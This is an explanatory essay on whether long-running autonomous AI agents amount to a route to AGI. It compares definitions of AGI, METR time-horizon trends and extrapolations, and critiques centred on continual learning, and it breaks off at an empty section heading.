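# Long-running autonomous AI work as a route to artificial general intelligence

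## Run length, task length and the meanings of AGI

The most capable AI models can now work for hours or days on a single problem with little or no human help. They write and test software, search for proofs and run experiments, and they correct many of their own mistakes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. Researchers, investors and forecasters disagree about whether longer stretches of autonomous work would amount to AGI and, if not, what else AGI would require.

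Some argue that current kinds of models, given more time and better tools, will produce superhuman results, and that this is AGI or close enough to it. Opponents answer that longer runs and larger models will not produce some human abilities, especially lasting learning from experience, and that AGI will first require new methods. A third group expects long-running agents to matter mainly because they can do AI research, and so might find the missing methods themselves.

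Some of this disagreement concerns facts about the models, but much of it arises because people use "long" and "AGI" to mean different things.

### How an autonomous run works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time (a token is about three quarters of an English word). To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. The scaffold gives the model the task and a list of tools, and the model writes an action, such as a search query or a command to run a program. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the text. The model then uses the task, its earlier steps and the new result to write the next action. The loop repeats until the model indicates that the work is finished or reaches a limit on time or tokens. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

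*2026: This is AGI*, an essay the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published at the start of that year, describes a hypothetical run of this kind. A founder asks an agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent starts by searching job titles on LinkedIn and gets hundreds of profiles, which reveal little about who is good at the job. It then turns to recordings of conference talks, finds more than 50 speakers, drops those without a real following on Twitter, and looks for signs that the rest might want to leave their employers. After 31 minutes, it drafts an email to one candidate. The agent switches from job titles to talks without being told to, because the text it is working from includes the unhelpful results of the first search.

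Everything the model can take into account at one step must fit in its context window, which holds a fixed maximum number of tokens. Long runs overflow it. One common remedy is compaction, in which the model writes a summary of what it has done and what remains, and the scaffold clears the window and restarts the loop from the summary. The model can also keep notes in files and read them back later. Either way, a detail left out of the summary or the notes may be lost for good. This loss can be serious in a task such as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what the earlier attempts were. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, gives this as a typical multi-hour task.

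Notes do not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which normally stay the same throughout a run. A model that has spent a week on one company's code therefore starts the next week no more skilled than before, apart from what the notes hold. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job, would require more than notes. Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sketched one approach in an episode of the company's podcast, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). New information would go into a store something like human episodic memory, and a further process would gradually train it into the underlying model.

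A scaffold can also start several copies of the model. The lead agent assigns a piece of the work to a sub-agent, which does it in its own context window and returns a short report. This saves room in the lead agent's window and lets the pieces proceed in parallel. It suits work whose pieces do not depend on one another, since a sub-agent has only the information the lead agent passed on and whatever it finds itself.

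### Run length, task length and reliability

Suppose an agent can write a program in ten hours that would take a skilled engineer two weeks, and it succeeds in four attempts out of ten. The run length is ten hours, the time the agent spends. The task length is two weeks, the time a skilled person would need. The reliability is four in ten. A claim about one of these measures does not establish the other two.

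Run length and task length often differ widely. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It attributes much of the difference to agents taking fewer actions, because they look up less and often write code in one attempt that a person would develop by trial and error. A run of an hour or two can therefore complete a task that would take a person a full day. An agent can also run for ten hours without making progress. Clock time also depends on factors unrelated to ability, such as the speed of a provider's computers, so METR does not publish exact completion times. A token count is a steadier measure, though a verbose model uses more tokens for the same work.

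On METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because the problems could be given to a thousand people at once. Finding one fact in ten million words of text is also a short task, because the text could be divided among many readers. Many sub-agents working in parallel can therefore use an enormous amount of computing on work that is short in this sense.

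METR's time horizon combines task length and reliability. It is the task length, measured by how long a person would take, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR says that it measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can work alone. An agent's reliability can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised might care more about a 99% horizon, which METR does not report because an accurate figure would need many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects the 99% trend to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%.

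### What goes into the ability

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd names four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference-time compute, and scaffolding. He judged in October 2026 that all four were still working.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and training slightly adjusts its weights after each error. This gives it most of its knowledge of facts, languages and code.

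Next comes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can test, such as a formal proof or a program with a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. This requires a quick and trustworthy test, but no worked solution from a person. Sequoia Capital credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to stay on track for longer, and treats scaffolds as a necessary complement that works around the limits training has not removed.

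Inference compute is the computing a model uses to work on a problem, as opposed to the computing used to train it. It can be used for longer reasoning before each action, more actions, or many attempts side by side. A longer run is another way to use it. Sequoia dates the rise of inference compute to o1, a model OpenAI released in late 2024 that reasoned at length before answering.

### What people mean by AGI

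Legg says in Google DeepMind's podcast that he suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a colleague, Ben Goertzel, who wanted a title for a book about machines with broad abilities. Legg meant it as the name of a field of study. (A 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security had already used the term, though neither man knew it.) People online soon began asking when AGI would arrive. They were using the term for a kind of machine, so it needed a definition. Legg says that when he talks to people who expect AGI in fifteen or twenty years, he often finds that they define it differently, and that in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen.

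Sequoia Capital uses the loosest definition in the dispute, describing AGI as "the ability to figure things out". The firm presents this as an investor's working definition with no technical standing. Figuring things out takes some knowledge, the ability to reason over it, and the ability to try one approach after another until something works. Sequoia matches these to pretraining, inference compute and long-running agents, and concludes that AGI is already here. Its definition sets no minimum for breadth or reliability. In the same essay, Sequoia acknowledges that agents lose context and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction, and it estimated that they could work reliably for about 30 minutes.

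In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo replaces the single threshold with a more exact scale. To count as a t-AGI, a system must do better than most experts could in time t, and it must do so across most kinds of cognitive work. A 1-second AGI beats them at trivia and recognising objects, and a 1-hour AGI at exams, short articles and most office tasks, such as diagnosing a patient. A 1-day AGI develops new apps and reviews scientific papers better than most experts could in a day. A 1-month AGI is better than they are at founding a startup or making new scientific discoveries. A 1-year AGI beats people at nearly everything, because longer projects can almost always be split into parts that can be done without understanding the whole. Ngo also defines a (t,n)-AGI, which beats any group of n people working together for time t. He typically uses "superintelligence"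 to mean a system that could outperform all eight billion people working for a year.

In this definition, t is the time given to the human experts. Ngo deliberately leaves out how long the AI runs and how many copies of it work at once, so a 1-month AGI might take an hour or half a year to do the work. METR's time horizon is also measured in hours, but it is based on successes on tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Ngo requires better work than most experts produce, on most cognitive tasks of any kind. An agent with a 16-hour time horizon might be far short of a 16-hour AGI, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

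One reader of Ngo's post, who had spent a month or two working out how to think about a new type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), objected that tasks which take a person a month can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. The reader's examples were summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a strange device. The reader expected language models to manage the summary fairly soon, but never the research without new algorithms, because the researcher spends that month building new concepts. Ngo replied that AI need not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time, only closer together than people would otherwise expect. Another reader pointed out that learning to be a surgeon takes more than a year and does not split into independent parts. Both objections are about learning during the work, and if they are right, t is a poor guide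 to the difficulty of long tasks.

Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. This is a lower bar than Ngo's comparison with experts, but it allows fewer gaps. Legg would test for it in two stages. The system first attempts a large set of tasks on which researchers know how ordinary people perform, and it is not AGI if it fails any of them. If it passes, a team of people gets a month or two, and full access to its inner workings, to look for an ordinary cognitive task it cannot do, and it fails if they find one. In December 2025 Legg thought that models would still fail. He cited weak continual learning and weak visual reasoning, such as trouble counting the lines that meet at one point of a network diagram, though he saw no fundamental obstacle in either. Above minimal AGI he places "full AGI", which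 covers everything human minds have achieved, including new physical theories and great symphonies.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and now runs it, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to that upper level. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his proposed "Einstein Test", which checks whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 can derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Most people would fail that test, and a system would not need to pass it to count as Legg's minimal AGI.

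### When Legg and Hassabis expect AGI

In December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, with full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Legg himself was less precise in Google DeepMind's podcast, where he said minimal AGI could be one year away or five and guessed about two.

Hassabis said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, which points to late 2028 or 2029. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), traces his earlier statements. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, and in June he said three to five years. Kanchwala cautions that other outlets attribute longer forecasts to Hassabis from early in the year, so the size of the shift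 is uncertain.

The two forecasts look similar but use different definitions of AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027 and Legg's gap of three to six years still held, full AGI would arrive between about 2030 and 2033. Hassabis, whose definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, expects it sooner.

### One system, several verdicts

The definition of AGI became a public argument in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that does all economically valuable work at least as well as people. Brockman now spoke of AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026),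 in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took the remark as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term. Specialists in Australia questioned OpenAI's claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The AI policy researcher Helen Toner would drop the word altogether. Toner (2026) argues that the first ChatGPT was already general in a meaningful way in 2022, though it was below human level in most respects.

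A hypothetical system that can run for two weeks without help shows where the definitions of AGI differ. It does better than most experts on most cognitive tasks that an expert can finish in a day, in law and medicine as well as programming. It does well on month-long projects when it has an automatic test to work towards, but poorly when the goal is vague. It regularly miscounts the lines in a simple network diagram. It loses what it learns on one job before the next unless its notes contain it, and a version with no knowledge of physics after 1911 does not arrive at general relativity.

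This system is AGI by Sequoia's definition, because it can figure things out. On Ngo's scale it is a 1-day AGI but not yet a 1-month AGI. It is not minimal AGI, because Legg's team of testers would discover its failures on diagrams within days. It doesn't meet OpenAI's old definition because it fails at vague month-long projects, and it doesn't meet Hassabis's because it could not come up with general relativity.

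If the system could read diagrams correctly and learn from its work as an ordinary employee does, it might well pass Legg's test, but it would still fail Hassabis's. If its makers instead left those faults alone and let it run for a year rather than two weeks, its result on Sequoia's test would stay the same. Its result on Ngo's would change only if the extra time made its month-long work better than what most experts produce, and its result on Legg's would change only if a system that had miscounted the lines for two weeks somehow stopped doing so later in the year.

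## The case that longer autonomous work leads to AGI

People who expect long-running agents to lead to AGI think that AI models already reason well enough for a great deal of expert work, and have mainly lacked the ability to keep working on a problem for long. They see the models as having been in much the same position as a clever scientist who could never think about a problem for more than five minutes, and so would make no breakthroughs.

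### Tokens as working time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early version of the argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could use only a few hundred tokens of reasoning effectively, and that it got stuck or went off course when it reasoned for much longer. He asked what the model could do if it could use millions of tokens effectively.

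Aschenbrenner's answer depends on converting tokens to hours. He treated a token as a word of a person's internal monologue, and assumed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute and work 40 hours a week. At that rate, a working week is 240,000 tokens, and a million tokens is just over four working weeks. Several million tokens therefore correspond to several months of work, while the few hundred that GPT-4 could use correspond to a few minutes. Aschenbrenner argued that a model able to use that much time well would be far more capable, even if its intelligence per token stayed the same.

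He suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach models the skill they were missing, an "outer loop" in which they plan, try an approach, notice mistakes and try something else. He also pointed to a 2021 study of the board game Hex, in which about 16 times more computing during play made up for ten times less computing in training. If language models behaved similarly, ten thousand times more thinking might improve them as much as a thousand times more pretraining, which he compared to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so extra thinking could make up for much less training in ordinary work.

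Besides longer thinking, Aschenbrenner expected models to operate computers and to absorb a company's documents and habits as a new employee does. He expected their training to use roughly 100,000 times more computing than GPT-4's by the end of 2027, counting better algorithms as extra computing. He thought the result would resemble a remote worker who could complete a weeks-long project independently. He defined AGI as AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and called its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He also acknowledged that progress could stall if training data ran out, and that models might never become more than expert chatbots.

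### Brown and Pachocki on thinking for weeks

Noam Brown, who helped create OpenAI's first reasoning models, expected thinking time to grow in much the same way. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), he said that models that then thought for three minutes would later think for three hours, then three days, then three weeks. He thought cost would limit this growth, and so would the wait for results, because a laboratory that waits three weeks for each result cannot improve its models quickly. He called this delay the strongest case for expecting AGI to take a long time.

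Thinking time did grow. In *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) wrote that o1 thought for seconds and o3, a later reasoning model, for minutes. The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and scaffolded systems now work for days or weeks. He also asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in a good scaffold, could think for weeks before its scores on some benchmarks stopped rising. Palazzolo, in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder*, reports that he said at a machine-learning conference that year that models would soon "work for weeks or indefinitely".

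Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a company livestream in October 2025 that it would be acceptable to let a model think with an entire data centre for a truly important scientific breakthrough, according to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*. Aigazine also reported that he wanted to dedicate whole data centres to the hardest problems. At the same event, OpenAI set two goals. By September 2026 it wanted a research assistant as capable as an intern, and by 2028 a "legitimate AI researcher" that would be fully automated (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). The Decoder reported that Pachocki has since spoken of "a whole research lab in a data center", with people still setting the goals. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal. Its system carries out well-defined research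 tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Runs of this length can test Aschenbrenner's conversion of tokens into working time. Brown told No Priors that the UK AI Security Institute had found models still improving after 100 million tokens. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, that is a million minutes, or more than eight working years. Yet in another 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, Brown said that AI could not yet do most things that take a person even one year.

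His example was a thought-provoking novel, which he had chosen in 2017 as a sign of AGI. A novel is at least 100,000 tokens long, or about 17 hours of thought at Aschenbrenner's rate, but a good novelist may spend more than a year on it. Brown thought existing models could probably write such a novel with the right scaffold, though he would prefer to see it done with a light one. Aschenbrenner's calculation gives the time a person would need to think a certain number of words. Using it to forecast ability also requires assuming that a model's hundred-millionth token is worth as much as its first, and Brown's evidence suggests it is worth much less.

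Brown does not think that more time helps with everything. He told Latent Space that a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting better at it, and that models likewise needed a certain level of ability before extra thinking helped much. A model that does not know when Abraham Lincoln was born will not work it out in a week. More time does help with a sudoku, which anyone can solve eventually by trying numbers until they fit. Brown places most tasks between these two cases, and he said in June 2026 that no amount of thinking time would yet let models do everybody's job.

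### Sequoia's version

Brown also reviewed a draft of the January 2026 essay in which Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital announced that AGI had arrived. Their definition of AGI has three ingredients. Knowledge came with ChatGPT in 2022, reasoning came with o1, and iteration came around the turn of 2026, when Claude Code and other coding agents became able to work for long stretches.

Grady and Huang then argue that agents, like generally intelligent people, can now work for hours, fix their own mistakes and decide what to do next. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an agent might do all of that in software and very little of it elsewhere. To show breadth, the essay suggests the practical test of whether a customer can "hire" the agent, and lists products that do the work of a legal associate, a medical specialist, a recruiter and a chip designer, among others. Different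 companies built most of these products, each for one kind of job, so the list shows that agents are used for many jobs, but not that any one agent could do them all.

The two write that they "are investors," and they urge founders to build companies around long-running agents. Sequoia makes its money by funding such companies, so it has an interest in founders taking that advice.

### The argument in five premises

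The strongest version of the case combines Aschenbrenner's reasoning with Sequoia's:

1. Valuable intellectual work takes time. "Most useful cognitive work humans do is longer horizon," as Aschenbrenner puts it, and lasts for hours, weeks or months.
2. Current kinds of models already have most of the ability that such work requires. Aschenbrenner thought they needed only "a few extra skills on top".
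3. Training and scaffolds can supply those skills. Grady and Huang call the agents' remaining failures "increasingly fixable".
4. The length of the tasks that agents can finish will keep growing until it covers work that takes people months or years. For Grady and Huang, this is the "one exponential curve to bet on".
5. Agents that can do long software tasks will also be able to do long tasks of other kinds. Grady and Huang call coding agents "the first example", with more to come.

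The conclusion is that AI will be able to do the full range of long intellectual work, or "basically all cognitive jobs" in Aschenbrenner's phrase, and that this ability is AGI.

Few people dispute the first premise. Critics who think AGI needs new methods reject the second, because they regard learning on the job as more than a small extra skill. The fourth and fifth are unnecessary under Sequoia's loose definition of AGI, since the firm believes today's agents already qualify. Both are essential under any stricter definition, and the evidence for the fourth comes from a trend.

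### Extrapolating the trend

METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially. The original estimate was that it doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated figures from early 2026, puts the more recent pace at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

Suppose a model has just reached a horizon of 40 hours, a working week. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long. Five doublings multiply the horizon by 32 and six by 64, so a fiftyfold increase takes about 5.6 doublings. That is 20 months at the faster pace and 40 months at the slower one. The same sum gives dates for longer tasks:

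| Target horizon | Hours | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 167 | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| A working year | 2,000 | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Ten working years | 20,000 | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |
| A hundred working years | 200,000 | 12.3 | 44 months | 86 months |

Sequoia Capital extrapolated from the seven-month pace to predict that agents would reliably complete tasks that take an expert a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. If OpenAI is right about its research intern, AI could do some tasks that take a few days almost two years before Sequoia's date for one-day tasks. But Sequoia was predicting reliable work of any kind, while OpenAI was describing well-defined research tasks that people direct.

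One of Sequoia's examples of a century-long task is cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials. A century of working time is 200,000 hours, or one hour per trial. Work that divides up this easily counts as short under METR's definition. Another of Sequoia's examples, rewriting the entire US tax code to make it coherent, is a better candidate for a very long task because a change to one part can affect many others.

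The calculation also depends on the pace holding. *METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: models will master all the benchmark tasks without being AGI, the fast pace is temporary, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. Its best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because AI companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their training compute and cannot keep multiplying it so quickly once that share is large. It also allowed that progress could accelerate if models became useful enough to speed up research inside the companies.

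Slower growth in computing overall could also slow progress. Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks, Expert Developers, and the Work Between Benchmarks*, asked how much later agents would reach month-long tasks if that growth slowed around 2028. If progress is proportional to growth in computing, halving that growth doubles the time task length takes to double. If the growth halved midway through the 20 months in the table, the remaining 10 months would become 20, for a total of 30.

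Even if the pace holds, an agent with a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours would fail at half of its year-long projects. It could be very useful where failures do little harm and are easy to detect, but it would be a poor replacement for an employee whose mistakes might go unnoticed for months.

### Growth faster than any exponential

Another argument from trend holds that horizons must eventually grow faster than the table allows. Suppose a system's horizon is the longest time *t* at which it can match human experts, much as in Ngo's scale. An AGI that matches experts on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, but an exponential curve has a finite value on any given date. If such an AGI arrives on some date, the horizon must have grown faster than any exponential by then. METR made a version of this argument in the paper that introduced its time horizon.

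Such growth does not require a sudden jump. If one doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time is 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + ... months, which approaches 70 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into less than six years. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, they fit into three years.

Later doublings in task length may come more easily. To go from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks, an agent has to plan, keep track of its progress and recover from mistakes. Someone who can do all that for a year probably has most of the skills needed for a ten-year project. But this is an intuition about people, who keep learning as they work, and it might not hold for a model that depends on its notes.

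A more basic problem is that the argument uses "horizon" in two senses. METR's horizon depends on how often AI succeeds, while the other depends on whether AI equals experts. METR's could double every seven months for a billion years and still be finite, and the AI might still be worse than people at some things. Only the horizon that compares AI with experts has to become infinite, and METR's trend does not measure it.

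The argument also assumes that AGI will arrive. It describes what the curve must do if AGI comes by a certain date, but gives no reason to expect that it will. Someone who expected ordinary exponential growth to be enough should, if anything, forecast a later date, because AGI would now require something more.

AGI might need only a finite horizon, though nobody knows how long it would have to be. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, after many able mathematicians had failed. METR bases its task lengths on successful human attempts, so by its method this might count as a seven-year task, though hardly anyone could have done it even in seventy years. An AI that succeeded at half of all tasks like this one would have a horizon of only seven years, but it would outdo nearly every living expert.

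### A trend with no finish line

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, warns against extrapolating trends that have no clear finish line. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarizes him as saying that even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI. AI has repeatedly gone from poor to near-perfect scores on a benchmark, and each time people have found another layer of ability beyond it, so there might be one more layer left or ten.

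Ord illustrates this with mathematics. Until the 20th century, he says, mathematicians spent something like half their time on numerical calculation, which calculators then took over. Software later did the same with much of algebra. Neither change ended the profession, because mathematicians still had to prove theorems, choose which questions were worth asking, and invent the concepts needed to ask them. Ord accepts that AI might come to do all of this too. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a hundred. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of scientific progress, which is more demanding than most definitions of AGI.

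Supporters of the extrapolation have a good reply to part of this, which is that even a large mistake about the required task length would shift the forecast by only a year or two, as long as growth stays exponential. The table uses 2,000 hours because a working year is a convenient length. If the true requirement is ten times longer, reaching it would take 3.3 more doublings, which adds 12 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one.

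The reply works only if task length is what separates current models from AGI. If they lack an ability that METR's tasks do not test, the horizon could pass a century without leading to AGI. Ord's further layers of mathematics could require such an ability, since inventing a new field is not simply a longer version of proving a theorem.

### From software to everything else

The argument therefore depends most on the fifth premise. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields. Finishing software projects that take a skilled engineer a year would not by itself show that an agent could run a hospital department or build up a business for a year. Without the fifth premise, the other four support only the conclusion that AI will become an extraordinarily capable programmer.

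Brown's main reason for believing that skill does transfer is Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. He told Latent Space in 2025 that the agent does this very well, even though no automatic test can determine whether a report is good. But writing reports is only one kind of open-ended work, and the premise has to hold for all of them. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. He also argued that AI can become very useful, or very dangerous, without matching every human ability. That may well be true, but the gap between easily measured and hard-to-measure abilities would remain, even if it mattered less.

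Brown encountered this gap when he used models to build poker programs. The models made the algorithms from his doctoral research about a thousand times faster, an improvement that was easy to measure. When he asked for a new algorithm better than his own or any that other researchers had published, they failed, even with a lot of time. He told No Priors in June 2026 that he thought this ability might arrive as coding and mathematics had, improving with each release until it suddenly became good enough to use.

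## The case that longer runs and more scaling are not enough

Some critics accept that agents will complete increasingly long software projects but doubt that this leads to AGI. They think current models lack something people have, and that neither longer runs nor larger models will supply it. They disagree about what is missing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks it is the ability to learn on the job. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, says that language models imitate people and do not learn from experience. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks they generalise far worse than people do. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks they have no adequate model of the world.

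### Learning on the job

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recounts a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one, and that AI would struggle with this. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job is full of small tasks like this one. Employers do not build a training programme for each task, because people learn them from a few remarks and some practice.

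At the time, AI companies were paying for simulated environments in which models practised using web browsers or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this was pointless if models would soon learn such skills themselves, and that AGI was not close if they would not. But even if models would soon learn these skills themselves, a company might teach a model Excel to earn money from it now. Patel accepted that it makes sense to teach every copy of a model to use common tools, but he thought most jobs depend far more on knowledge specific to one company, which models had no efficient way to acquire.

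Notes carry some of an agent's experience forward, and the tools for keeping them have improved. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used to rely on compaction, which risked losing details. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a feature that keeps notes from one context window to the next and lets the model search earlier windows for anything the notes leave out. An agent with this feature forgets less, but even excellent notes can't replace practice. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel compared working from notes to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try it once, write down what went wrong, and hand the page to another beginner.

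Models do learn quickly within a session. As a model reads, it stores a set of numbers for every token in its context window and draws on them when it writes, so it can use a fact that appeared only once. Training instead makes small changes to weights that all the model's knowledge shares. Patel illustrates the difference with Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, which stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window. Its training compressed 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion weights, or 0.075 bits per token, which is about 35 million times less than the context window holds for each token.

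Optimists reply that a large enough context window could make changes to the weights unnecessary. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, the window could hold six months of work. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 240,000 tokens a week, that is about 6 million tokens. In Llama's format they would fill 2 terabytes, roughly 14 times the size of the model, and every job would need its own store. Newer designs need less memory per token, and Patel does not think architecture is the main bottleneck. But whatever a model learns in one context window is unavailable to its other copies. Patel also thinks people generalise better because they compress their experience into a few intuitions and forget most of the detail.

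Changing a model's weights takes an enormous number of examples. Patel estimates that models in training learn about a millionth as efficiently as humans from each example. Cursor, a coding tool, continually retrains the model that suggests its users' next edits, but that model handles more than 400 million requests a day and uses all of them to learn one thing, which suggestions people accept. A model learning one company's working habits would have far less data. A careless update can also overwrite what a model had already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

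One method under discussion in 2026 was on-policy self-distillation. Suppose a model has worked on a company's code for a week and still has all of that work in its context window. A copy without that context attempts a similar task. For each token the copy writes, the method compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to the possible next tokens, then adjusts the copy's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the experienced model's. This requires no automatic test of success, and it gives feedback on every token instead of only at the end. It also avoids training the model to recite the week's transcript, which would not make it better at the job. However, the copy can learn only what the experienced model learned from its context. And once the copy makes a mistake, the comparison becomes less useful, because the experienced model would never have been in that position.

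Patel's more speculative suggestion, which he calls dreaming, is that a model could build simulations of its work and practise in them. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, did something similar with Atari games, though these are much easier to simulate than a company. Patel thinks that after two hours with a new game, EfficientZero would probably beat a human beginner who had played for as long, because it played dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one.

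Researchers at Anthropic were more confident. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, thought continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a solution in 2026. Patel had said in December 2025 that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and with a month of 2026 left, he still thought models lacked basic learning abilities.

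Yet Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) explains how he reconciles the new forecast with his old objection. He says GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor. He now thinks AI can become excellent at AI research without learning as people do, and that this research will then make AI more generally capable. In December 2025, he had called a very similar idea "super implausible" because the automated researchers would lack learning abilities that children have.

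### Learning from experience

Sutton said in a Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. One of the interviewers, Sonya Huang, had co-written the firm's announcement that AGI had arrived. Sutton also objected to the term "continual learning", because he thinks all learning is continual.

He objects first that pretraining teaches a model what a person would probably write in a given situation, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts, by trying something, seeing the result and adjusting. A model trained on a thousand accounts of learning to ride a bicycle could write a convincing new account without ever having had to keep its balance.

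This fits the models of 2022 better than those of 2026. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is learning from experience in much the same sense as in Sutton's own textbook. But the model learns from exercises that a company has built, and it normally stops learning before customers use it. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think both are serious faults. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent can learn only an approximation of it, which the agent must keep updating. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning in this way.

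Computer use shows how much progress can depend on the available training exercises. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website, yet Patel observed in June 2026 that models had improved at computer use much more slowly than at programming. He thinks one reason is that a company can give a thousand agents identical copies of a programming exercise, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept practising on its checkout page. Developers can get around this by building replicas of popular websites, but they can't replicate an election campaign or a young company and run it a thousand times to see which decisions worked. Models have since improved at computer use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July.

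Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm from his research group. It repeatedly resets a small share of a network's least-used units to random values so that the network can keep learning. The group's published tests used networks far smaller than today's language models. Oak Lab is aiming for a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, but this goal is not evidence that the approach will work at that size.

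### Generalising from few examples

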